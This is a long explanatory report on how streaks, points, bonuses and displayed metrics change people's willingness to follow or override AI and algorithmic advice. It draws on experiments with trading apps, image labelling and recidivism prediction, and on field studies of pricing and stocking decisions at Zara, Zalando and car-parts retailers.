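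GitHub's programmers lost their streak counters through no fault of their own, but streaks more often end because the person missed a day. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven studies of how an intact or broken streak affects the wish to continue. More than 4,000 people took part, according to the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*.

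In one study, everyone did four strength exercises in a row, but an app notified some of them that it had not logged the last one. Of those whose streak was intact in the app, 66% chose another strength exercise next, compared with 58% of those whose streak was broken. Both groups knew they had done all four exercises, so only the app's record could explain the gap.

A broken streak can also be worse than no streak. In a language-learning study, people whose streak had ended were less likely to persist when the app drew attention to the break than when it did not. The effect of a break was larger when people blamed themselves and smaller when they could repair the streak. Almost half of participants were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or restore a streak. Silverman and Barasch conclude that maintaining a logged streak becomes a goal in itself.

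Employers can use the same tendency by tying pay to streaks. *The Motivating Power of Streaks* reports six experiments with 4,493 people, some of whom earned more for each task the longer they kept going without a break. They completed more work than people on a flat rate, even when the flat rate paid more. Katie Mehr, one of the researchers, says in the University of Alberta's *Hot streaks boost productivity, study shows* (2025) that this would not hold if the difference in pay were huge.

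### Points for trading

Many share-trading apps use points, alerts or rankings to keep people engaged. Regulators worry about this because small investors who trade more tend to earn less. Two regulators paid for randomised experiments, which have the comparison group that the GitHub study lacked.

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) describes a trial with 2,430 Canadians. Each had $10,000 in play money to invest in six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. They earned about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on their final balance. Trading was free. One group received 100 points for every purchase or sale, and 1,200 points were worth one cent, so even the most active trader made less than eight cents from them. Another group saw a list of the most traded stocks, and a control group had neither the points nor the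 list.

The control group averaged 18.4 trades and the points group 25.5. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers put the increase at 39%. The list of popular stocks did not lead people to trade more, but it did shift their trading toward the listed stocks, which made up 50% of the value they bought and sold, compared with 44% in the control group. Neither feature affected how widely people spread their money or how much they had at the end.

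The seven extra trades earned a participant just over half a cent. They cost nothing, since there were no fees and final balances were much the same. The trial therefore shows that a tiny reward can influence people who have little reason to act otherwise, but not that they would give up something they valued for points.

The second trial tested that more directly. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. The researchers gave 9,140 people the equivalent of 50p each to invest over five minutes. Every trade after the first allocation carried a 2% fee. Participants could leave the trading screen at any time and earn a penny for each short code they typed. Because prices moved unpredictably around a fixed rate of growth, the best plan was to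 invest everything once, stop trading and type codes.

| Feature | Effect on number of trades | Effect on share of trades in the riskiest investments |
|---|---|---|
| Points towards a £10 prize draw | +12% | +2 percentage points |
| Frequent pop-ups about price moves | +11% | +3.5 percentage points |
| Leaderboard of traders | Not significant | Not significant |
| Prices flashing red and green | Not significant | Not significant |

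The control group made 13.6 trades on average, 36% of them in the riskiest investments. None of the features made final portfolios riskier across all participants, but every feature except the flashing prices did so among those under 35. The points did not favour riskier investments, but the pop-ups mentioned only medium- and high-risk ones, which may explain why the pop-ups drew people towards risk.

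Each purchase carried a 70% chance of winning points. The prize draw was worth about 0.1p to the average participant, or less than 0.01p for each of their roughly 15 trades, while each additional trade was associated with a fall in returns of about 0.05p. So on average, participants who saw points were trading at a loss, although the sums were tiny and they may have valued a chance of £10 at more than its expected value.

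They lost more by neglecting the other task. In all four groups with an added feature, people typed between 8% and 25% fewer codes than the control group, which cost them between 1p and 4p each. The leaderboard and the flashing prices took time away from typing without significantly increasing the number of trades. The extra attention didn't make people better informed either, as none of the groups looked up past performance and risk scores more often, and those who saw flashing prices did so less.

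Gathergood and colleagues suggest that their points had a smaller effect than Ontario's because of the fee. The designs also differed in other ways. Ontario's participants were guaranteed their points and had nothing else to do. The British participants had only a chance of earning points, which counted towards a chance of a prize, and they had a paid task available on another screen.

Both trials were simulations with very little money at stake. The FCA has since studied real trading records and found significantly worse returns among people who used apps with many engagement features. That fits the concern about overtrading, but people choose their own apps, and those who like frequent trading may prefer apps with more of these features.

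### Weak, absent and helpful effects

Game elements often have less effect than their reputation suggests. Besides the leaderboard in the British trial, Gathergood and colleagues cite a 2023 French experiment by Broihanne in which confetti and encouraging messages had no effect on risk-taking. In an experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, badges and celebratory messages raised trading volume by only 5.2%, though the increase was 12.5% among people who said they liked that sort of design.

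Reviews of gamified teaching also report modest average effects. Sailer and Homner's meta-analysis estimated gains of about 0.49 standard deviations in students' knowledge and about 0.25 in their skills and behaviour, though the second estimate was less stable among the more rigorous studies. For trading apps, the Ontario Securities Commission's researchers found very few studies of any kind.

The direction of the effect depends on what earns the reward. Broihanne's participants, who could win badges with no cash value, moved money into the risky investment when the badges rewarded risky portfolios and into the safe one when they rewarded safe portfolios. In 2026 the Ontario Securities Commission published an experiment with more than 4,000 Canadians on helpful uses of game elements. TradeInformer's *Canadian regulator's study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour* reports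 that each of the four features tested increased diversification by 3.5% to 4.5%. The gain is small, but financial advisers recommend spreading money across investments.

### From trades and streaks to overrides

None of these people had to judge whether a suggestion was right, so an extra trade or day of coding does not count as over-reliance. The British trial comes closest, because one plan was best and people departed from it more often when they could win points. But nobody recommended trades to them, so they had no adviser's accuracy to weigh against their own.

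Keeping a GitHub streak took some work every day, and letting it end was easier. With an adherence metric, following the AI is both easier than overriding it and better for the score. An adherence streak might therefore change behaviour even if people valued it less than GitHub's programmers valued theirs.

Participants in the trading trials could gain or lose only pennies, far less than is at stake in most jobs. The results may therefore apply better to a planner whose pay doesn't depend on how much fruit spoils than to one whose bonus does.

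The work on badges suggests looking at when people override as well as how often. If a planner earns a reward for accepting 95% of suggestions in a month, they have most reason to avoid an override when they are close to 95% near the end of the month. Early in the month, or at 80% with two days left, one more override makes little difference to whether they earn the reward. A firm could check for this by comparing overrides in the last week of the month with those in the first.

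Single-contribution days may have a counterpart too. If a planner's streak requires only one accepted suggestion a day, they can keep it going by accepting the order for carrier bags and still use their own judgment on the strawberries. Such a streak measures very little but also does little harm. If the streak instead ends at the first override, like the count of miles that Tesla shows its drivers, the planner can't override any suggestion without losing it.

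Silverman and Barasch's finding about repair suggests a way to soften that kind of streak. The software could let a planner restore a broken streak by writing down why they had changed the order. In the worked example, the planner would only have to type "rain on Saturday" to restore the 60-day streak.

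## Experiments that pay people to question AI advice

Unlike the trading trials, some experiments have shown people an AI's suggestion and varied what they earn for their answers. Nearly all of these use money instead of scores or streaks, and most pay for accuracy or independent work, whereas an adherence metric rewards agreement with the AI. They can still show how easily incentives change people's willingness to override an AI, and whether the extra overrides are good.

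### A bonus for independent answers

In an experiment with 180 people in the United States, Holstein and colleagues tested the remedy that follows from their acceptance-threshold model. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They first saw each photograph with the AI's label and its confidence in that label on a four-step scale. They could accept the label and move on, or go to a second screen and choose a category themselves, which left less time for the remaining photographs.

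The researchers used earlier data to pick ten photographs on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which people did better. They randomly assigned 60 participants to each of three pay schemes, all paying up to £1.80.

| Scheme | Pay for accepting a correct label | Pay for a correct independent answer |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p |
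| Targeted bonus | 3p | 9p when the AI was unsure, otherwise 3p |

On average, people accepted the label without trying to answer themselves on 50.5% of photographs with no bonus, 13.0% with the fixed bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. People in the targeted scheme accepted about 10% of labels when they could earn the bonus and 45% when they could not.

| Photographs | Measure | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
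|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard for both | Labels accepted | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| | Final answers correct | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI better | Labels accepted | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| | Final answers correct | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better | Labels accepted | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| | Final answers correct | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Most of the acceptance rates in this table are higher than the overall averages for the two bonus groups. This is probably because the researchers gave more weight to participants whose choices varied little, including those who almost never accepted a label, which lowered the overall averages.

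Both bonuses caused under-reliance. People rejected many labels they should have accepted on the photographs where the AI did better. The pay scheme encouraged this because, under the fixed bonus, a correct independent answer paid twice as much as a correct accepted one. People who ignored the extra time could therefore earn more by answering alone whenever they were more than half as likely as the AI to be right. When the targeted bonus was on offer, they only had to be more than a third as likely.

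Yet accuracy on those photographs went up. This may be partly because people turned down the AI's label and then entered the same label themselves. They did so on 45.4% of occasions under the fixed bonus, 31.8% under the targeted bonus and 17.3% with no bonus. Some participants said they did it for the money, since a few extra seconds doubled their pay for a label they already believed. But the measure also counts people who worked out the answer and honestly agreed with the AI, and such agreement will be more common when more people answer for themselves. Most of the 17.3% in the no-bonus group was presumably honest agreement, since those participants had nothing to gain.

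Accuracy over all the photographs was 64.3% with no bonus, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the fixed bonus harmed performance and the targeted bonus improved it, but differences this small may be due to chance. The improvement from the targeted bonus was 0.09 standard deviations, which would give a t-statistic of about 0.5 in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people. Significance usually requires about 2. The paper reports 5.0, from a weighted test that seems to treat the data as coming from many more people. Even the gain of seven percentage points on photographs where people did better would give only about 1.4 in the ordinary comparison. The falls in reliance are large enough to be significant in either test.

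The targeted bonus also slowed people down, and they found the task more mentally demanding. In five minutes they got through an average of 23.6 photographs, compared with 25.4 with no bonus and 26.9 with the fixed bonus. Multiplying these averages by the accuracy rates gives roughly 15 correct answers with the targeted bonus, 16 with none and 17 with the fixed bonus. A stock planner with a hundred orders to approve in a morning might reasonably prefer no bonus to the targeted one.

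### Stakes and "I don't know"

People who doubt an AI's answer can sometimes decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI advice makes them less likely to decline. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose questions that the AI in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Stronger models often answered most of them correctly, so the error rate is a poor guide to how often AI assistants err in general.

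In the first two experiments, participants neither gained nor lost money based on their answers. People without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Under these rules, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong.

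| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know", without → with stakes | Correct answers, without → with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once | None | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
| | On request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Reminder at every question | None | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| | On request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Reminder at every question | None | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
| | Shown automatically | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

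People asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake. They asked on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. They also overrode the advice more often. In the last experiment, everyone in the AI groups saw the advice, which was almost always wrong, so nearly every correct answer or "I don't know" was a justified override. These responses rose from about 8% of answers to 21% when money was at stake.

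The stakes did not restore people's willingness to say "I don't know". In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, people with both AI and stakes declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 32% for people with neither. The averages imply that people with both lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, while people with stakes but no AI lost about 3 cents. The AI seems to have made people feel they knew the answers. In the experiment that measured confidence, people's average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI or stakes and 76 with AI.

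Marcoccia and colleagues expected the AI to weaken the effect of the stakes on "I don't know" answers, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. They conclude that people can still use their own judgment when they have a reason to. However, the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, so the experiments could not detect under-reliance. The results would have looked just as good if the money had made people suspicious of everything the AI suggested.

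Shaw and Nave tested both good and bad AI advice in their work on what they call cognitive surrender. In one experiment, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This half rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while the other half rejected 20%. Faulty advice still made the first group less accurate, while accurate advice increased the benefit of the incentives. Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, it is unclear which made them more careful.

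### Feedback and pay for accuracy

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, varied money and feedback separately. They asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years of release. Participants made a prediction, saw the prediction of an algorithm that was about 66% accurate, and could then change their own. Half of them learned the true outcome after each of the first 15 cases. Nobody got feedback on the next 15, but correct predictions earned money. Some participants got 27 cents for any correct prediction, while others got 36 cents for correctly predicting one outcome (rearrest or no rearrest) and 18 cents for the other.

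The unequal rewards should have changed many predictions. A participant who earns 36 cents for correctly predicting a rearrest, and 18 cents for correctly predicting none, earns the most on average by predicting a rearrest whenever its probability is above one in three. With the rewards reversed, the probability has to be above two in three. Yet before seeing the algorithm's prediction, all the groups predicted rearrest in 57% to 59% of cases. The unequal rewards also did not affect how often people switched to the algorithm's prediction. Misunderstanding does not explain this, since 90% of those asked could state the rewards correctly.

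Feedback affected how often people agreed with the algorithm, even after the feedback had stopped. In one comparison, people who had received feedback agreed with the algorithm in 66% of the later cases, compared with 76% for those who had not. The study also found little evidence that people rely more on an algorithm that has often agreed with them.

These results conflict less with Holstein and colleagues' than they seem to. Fogliato and colleagues varied which kind of correct prediction paid more, but never paid anyone extra for disagreeing with the algorithm. They also split participants among 18 combinations of conditions, so they could have missed small effects. They measured how often people agreed with the algorithm after feedback, which does not show whether the additional disagreements were justified.

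*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in three of its experiments that people who learned the right answers adjusted their reliance to how good the advice was. Without that feedback, they may keep following a model that is always wrong. Workers often get only partial feedback. For example, if a planner cuts the strawberry order from forty crates to thirty and sells all thirty, nobody finds out whether the other ten would have sold.

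Paying people more for accuracy has had mixed effects. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* gave participants a large bonus in one half of the task and a small one in the other, and they over-relied on the AI less when the bonus was large. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), merely describing the payment in a way that put people under pressure led them to use the AI's advice more appropriately. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy had no significant effect. Raters with no AI help were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, while raters whose AI tool supplied search results and evidence were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it.

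Paying people for accuracy can also make them follow an algorithm more. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices. People paid for their own performance and people competing in a tournament both relied on the algorithm more than people on fixed pay. Greiner and colleagues contrast this with experiments from 1986 and 1990, in which incentives seemed to make people put effort into their own judgments when using the algorithm would have worked better.

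A simple explanation would fit most of these results. Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to choose whichever answer they think is better, so its effect on overrides depends on what they believe about the AI. Scoring them on how often they agree with the AI gives them a reason to accept every suggestion, including ones they doubt.

### A game that penalises AI words

*Nonslop* comes closer to gamification, although it discourages agreement with the AI. Its 74 players wrote 214 short responses to prompts while a small language model suggested the next word. The game is set in a future where ruling AIs try to learn from what remains of human individuality. In easy mode, using a suggested word set off screen effects and added to a visible tally. In hard mode, the game also blocked the word. A second model scored each response for relevance, grammar and coherence, and players needed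 10 out of 15 points to reach the next level.

Players mostly avoided the suggested words. They tried to use them most often when a prompt asked for an explanation, averaging 0.79 attempts per response, compared with 0.12 for creative prompts. This may be because people expect an explanation to have a right answer that the model may know. Results did not differ significantly between easy and hard mode.

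The data support little more than a description of how these players behaved. There was no penalty-free comparison group, and a player who typed a suggested word may have thought of it independently. Of the 303 people who tried to load the game, 162 could not, mostly because their browser or network blocked the language model. Most players wrote only one or two responses, too few to show whether the penalty's effect wore off. No word was correct, so the results can't be used to separate good overrides from bad ones.

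### The missing experiment

A direct test would give some people a score, streak or badge for agreeing with an AI, give others none, and count correct and incorrect overrides separately. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The separate counts matter because a fall in overrides can be good or bad. Suppose that 25 of 100 suggestions are wrong, that overriding a wrong one always corrects it, and that overriding a right one always causes a mistake. In this invented example, a planner's streak cuts overrides from 30 to 15:

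| Situation | Wrong suggestions overridden | Right suggestions overridden | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the streak | 20 of 25 | 10 of 75 | 15 |
| Streak, planner gives up mainly the weakest overrides | 15 of 25 | 0 of 75 | 10 |
| Streak, planner gives up half of each kind | 10 of 25 | 5 of 75 | 20 |

The planner's acceptance rate rises from 70% to 85% in both cases, but mistakes fall by a third in one and rise by a third in the other. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a study of AI-assisted diagnosis, used suitable measures, calculating the share of wrong final answers separately for cases where the AI was wrong and cases where it was right. But it varied payments and how the risks were described, and had no game elements.

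Almog's experiment with freelancers is the nearest substitute for a direct test, because it randomly varied whether an evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, freelancers switched about 64% of the time if this was private and 56% if it was visible. Those whose switching was visible were no better at choosing when to switch. When Almog simulated cancelling 14% of the private group's switches at random, accuracy fell by almost exactly as much as visibility had lowered it.

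This resembles the last row of the table in reverse. A visible number changed how often people followed the AI without making them more selective. The effect may differ when the number rewards agreement, because accepting a suggestion takes no effort and people could stop examining the suggestions.

The freelancers' fear of a penalty was reasonable. When Almog paid some of them to pick out accurate colleagues, they marked colleagues down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. Telling freelancers that the evaluator already knew about their good track record did not reduce the effect.

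In August, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a trial called *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They planned to have 400 people count objects in pictures with help from an AI that is right two thirds of the time, and to vary the penalty for a wrong answer from 12.5 to 37.5 cents. The software records separately whether people look at a recommendation and whether they adopt it, which would help to show whether an incentive makes people ignore advice or consider it and then reject it. The registry does not yet list any results.

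### Small payments and long streaks

In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, the bonus was no larger for the thirtieth photograph than for the first, and participants who passed it up lost a few pence but kept what they had already earned. By contrast, a single override can wipe out a streak built up over months, and loss aversion makes that harder to accept. An experiment with a few minutes of small payments may therefore be a poor guide to whether a planner would give up a 60-day streak.

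A short experiment could also exaggerate the effect of an incentive. Online participants are there mainly for the money, and mislabeling a photograph of a bear harms nobody. A planner has a salary, perhaps takes some pride in the job, and sees how many strawberries go unsold. Over months the planner might also stop noticing the score. But Fogliato and colleagues suspect that small bonuses do not reproduce what people stand to lose in real decisions at all, and they had already raised the payments after a pilot study on loans found no effect.

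Holstein and colleagues note that long exposure to an incentive could also build or erode skill. A planner who accepts nearly every order for a year gets little practice at forecasting, and may eventually be right to trust the software more than their own judgment. The acceptance score would then have helped cause the loss of skill that justifies it. An experiment lasting a few minutes could not detect this loss, or the slow shift in goals that Nguyen calls value capture.

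People also have more time to find ways around a metric at work than in an experiment. Participants took less than five minutes to discover that they could collect a bonus for independent work by copying the AI. A planner who wants to keep a streak could accept the AI's recommendation of forty crates in the software, then phone the depot and cancel ten.

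## Zara: showing managers a revenue figure beside the algorithm's price

The experiments with small payments lasted only minutes, but managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, worked with a pricing algorithm for years, and their pay depended on the results. Zara wanted them to follow the algorithm more often, so it showed them how much revenue their sales were earning rather than scoring their agreement with it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined seven clearance sales between 2010 and 2013.

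### Setting clearance prices

Zara holds a clearance sale at the end of each season, usually for 10 to 12 weeks. One manager in each country, supported by a small committee, decides every week which prices to cut. Under company rules, prices can't go back up during the sale, and items that cost the same during the season must continue to share a price. If all the basic tops at €19.95 come down to €14.95, they join the tops already at that price, and the combined set shares one price until the sale ends.

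Before the algorithm, managers relied on a weekly report that showed how long each set of items would take to sell out, which was the remaining stock divided by current weekly sales. If 600 tops were left and 50 sold each week, the stock would last 12 weeks. With only six weeks of the sale left, the manager would normally cut the price. Managers also cut prices to merge two sets, which left them with fewer decisions. Most aimed to sell at least 90% of their stock.

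A shop can earn more by selling fewer items at a higher price. If it has 100 tops and could sell 80 of them at €15 or all of them at €10, it would earn €1,200 at the higher price and €1,000 at the lower one. Zara's algorithm forecast demand and recommended the prices with the highest predicted revenue over the whole sale, even if some stock remained unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

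Zara then introduced the tool country by country but left the final decision to managers. Those in countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the tool and could override it. In franchise countries, where another company owned the stores, managers could ignore it altogether. Because their pay rose with revenue, Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily. In the winter 2010 sale, they often did not:

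| Manager's decision | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca counted a decision as adherence only if the final price matched the recommendation exactly, so a manager who had already settled on that price counts as following the tool, and one who changed it by a few cents counts as overriding it. But many overrides were large. The tool's median recommended price cut was zero, while the median cut managers made was 19.9%.

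### Old habits and long lists of prices

The overrides fit the old rule about selling out. In both kinds of country, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the tool for each extra week the stock was expected to last. Zara had modelled the tool's screen on the old reports, so stock and sales figures were still prominent. The screen also showed revenue forecasts, but managers could see unsold clothes more easily than they could picture lost revenue.

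For each additional price in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers of Zara's own stores, who set prices among colleagues at the company's headquarters in Spain, may have felt a need to prove themselves, while franchise managers could hand over the work more comfortably. Similarly, Almog found that freelancers used AI advice less when an evaluator could see how often they took it.

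These explanations are tentative because company records show what managers did but not why. A manager might also have cut a price because of local conditions that the tool could not detect.

### Two changes to the screen

In the summer 2011 sale, Zara added a revenue figure called Y to the tool's screen. It compares what a product group has earned so far in the sale with what its initial stock would have been worth at full price:

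Y = 100 × clearance revenue / initial stock valued at regular prices

A group that began with €100,000 of stock, valued at full price, and had earned €35,000 would have a Y of 35. The value of the initial stock is fixed, so the prices that maximise revenue also maximise Y.

Managers could now see Y but couldn't easily tell whether a given value was good. A year later, Zara added each manager's own Y for the same product group and week of the previous year, along with the final figure from that year's sale. In a hypothetical case, a manager with a Y of 35 could see that the group had been at 31 at the same point the year before and had finished at 48.

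To estimate what these changes did, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used a difference-in-differences comparison:

Effect = (change in franchise adherence) − (change in own-store adherence)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in the algorithm's accuracy. The first screen change had no significant effect on franchises. After the second, franchise adherence, originally 46.4%, rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores. In the simplest version of the analysis, which controls for managers' experience and the number of stores, franchise adherence rose by about 8 points, while own-store adherence fell by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. The second change closed most of the gap between the two groups.

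According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, managers of Zara's own stores had begun to consider Y before it appeared on the screen, and their adherence rose slightly over the period. Based on the regression, that rise seems to be due to growing experience with the tool. Even after both changes, average adherence stayed below 70%.

### Limits of the comparison

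Zara changed the screen for all managers at once, so no group kept the old one. The own-store managers had helped design the changes. If the new figures also made them follow the tool more often, the subtraction removed part of the effect, so the 9.5-point estimate is too low.

The estimate could also be too high. Franchises started further behind and may have been catching up anyway. The analysis allows for experience but assumes its effect was the same in both kinds of country. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca reject the idea that the second change merely reminded managers that the tool existed, since the first change would have done that too. It is harder to rule out that franchise managers needed a year to get used to Y.

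The franchise managers who had followed the tool least raised their adherence the most. Adherence rose by 15.3 percentage points in the lowest quarter and 5.5 in the next, did not change in the third, and fell by 4.7 in the highest. Some of this convergence would have happened without any new display, because people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. This tendency would not explain why average adherence rose.

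The effect on revenue is even less certain. Y was generally higher in the winter 2013 sale than in the winter 2010 sale, but Zara disguised the values, and the study doesn't estimate how much of the improvement came from the new display. Fashions and economic conditions also changed in those three years. As a rough guide, if the pilot's 5.8% gain came from moving from no adherence to full adherence, and each recommendation was worth the same, another 9.5 points of adherence would add about 0.55% to clearance revenue. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who deviated more often earned less revenue, but unpredictable demand in their markets could have caused both the deviations and the lower revenue.

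### Why Zara left managers free to override

The revenue figure measured outcomes, so it did not penalise managers for overriding the tool. It probably worked by drawing attention to revenue, which managers already had a financial reason to care about. Managers could not use it to judge whether a particular override had been right, because each figure combined the results of many pricing decisions.

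Electronic monitoring has improved hand-washing in hospitals, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that medical staff must follow safety protocols, whereas Zara had deliberately allowed its managers to deviate from the algorithm's prices. They conclude that a company in Zara's position should help managers understand the tool rather than monitor them or force them to follow it. Some employers do enforce adherence through discipline, though.

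Keeping people involved also made practical sense, because managers sometimes know about a local trend or special day that the tool has missed, and pricing software can fail badly without supervision. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that automated sellers priced at $23 million, and a fault that cut the prices of thousands of products to a penny and cost some small traders up to £100,000.

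The study treats the tool's prices as the best on average, and overriding them as likely to lose revenue. The pilot supports this for the tool as a whole. But the study did not test which overrides lost money, so it cannot show whether the franchise managers gave up their bad overrides or their good ones.

### Overrides at a car-parts retailer

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested overrides at an American chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's software recommended removing parts from stores where they were selling too slowly. The merchants who chose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations.

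George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the experiment. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the company carried out the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The average was negative because most of the products were established or in decline, and the software made better decisions about those.

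New parts have no sales history for the software to learn from, but merchants can ask the manufacturers, who already supply the same parts to car dealers for warranty repairs and know which ones are starting to fail. In interviews, merchants said they often had such conversations. An adherence target would probably have raised the company's average profit, but it would also have discouraged merchants from using this information.

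Merchants may also override a tool to please someone else. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe another study of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer. Managers overrode 48% of recommendations. The researchers judged that about four in five of these overrides (38% of all decisions) probably should not have happened. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation they could possibly have improved.

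Some of the retailer's stores belonged to independent owners, who worried about tying up cash in stock and saw the software as a sales ploy. When managers overrode a recommendation for one of these stores, they reduced the stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. The changes pleased the owners but often removed parts that would have sold. A score for adherence might have helped managers resist this pressure, but it might also have discouraged their useful overrides.

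### Blocking overrides at Zalando

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets most prices and managers can replace them with lower ones. The algorithm prices each product separately in each country, while a manager's discount applies in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of these discounts.

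The researchers first ranked the overrides by comparing Zalando's forecasts of the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the lower-ranked half of overrides. The second covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides of every rank.

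| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | +14% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

The percentages compare products whose overrides Zalando blocked with similar products whose overrides it allowed. The 237% gain looks large partly because the starting point was low. When the lower-ranked overrides in the first experiment took effect, one half of the affected products made a loss on average.

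In the second experiment, blocking every override did not improve profit, and blocking the higher-ranked ones reduced it by about a third. Huelden and colleagues think good overrides helped because the algorithm works within safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change. Managers who know their part of the fashion market can exceed those limits when a bigger discount makes sense. The bad overrides may have come from overconfidence, or from applying one discount to countries with different demand.

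Huelden and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to choose which overrides to block. The first experiment came close to testing this policy and showed a large gain, but the gain for the lower-ranked half in the second could be due to chance. Both experiments ended within about two weeks. Blocking a discount leaves more stock to sell, and the results do not include any deeper price cuts Zalando may have needed later to clear it.

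### Choosing what people decide

Companies can also use people's knowledge without asking them to accept or reject each recommendation. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain correct the demand forecasts that an algorithm used to choose stock levels. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with the algorithm alone. The merchants were making a different decision from the one in the 2020 study, so the two results are not directly comparable.

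Figures in Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix show that the 20% of products with the highest total margins accounted for about 97% of the net gain. Among established products, merchants changed the forecast for 82% of those in the high-margin half and 79% of those in the low-margin half. Their changes to the low-margin half brought no significant profit, so they could have skipped much of that work.

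Kesavan and colleagues also found that better forecasts do not necessarily mean higher profits. A company could therefore judge merchants by an outcome, forecast accuracy, and still direct their effort to products that hardly affect its earnings.

Zalando has moved in a similar direction for its sales events. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a system that offers staff several complete sets of discounts. It chooses the discount d for each product that maximises

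long-term profit(d) + α × short-term revenue(d)

Staff compare the results for different values of α and decide how much long-term profit to give up for sales now. They can still change prices by hand. In 23 tests, the system earned about 6% more profit than the previous mix of algorithmic and manual pricing, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 11.0%. It also used new demand forecasts, so the tests do not show how much of the gain came from making fewer manual changes.

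In business-to-business sales, *Automating the B2B Salesperson* found that combining salespeople's judgment with an automated pricing model could earn more than either alone. But human changes to forecasts are generally unreliable. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Increases were more likely to reduce accuracy, while reductions, especially large ones, usually improved it. On that evidence, a stock planner who wants to reduce an order deserves more trust than one who wants to increase it.

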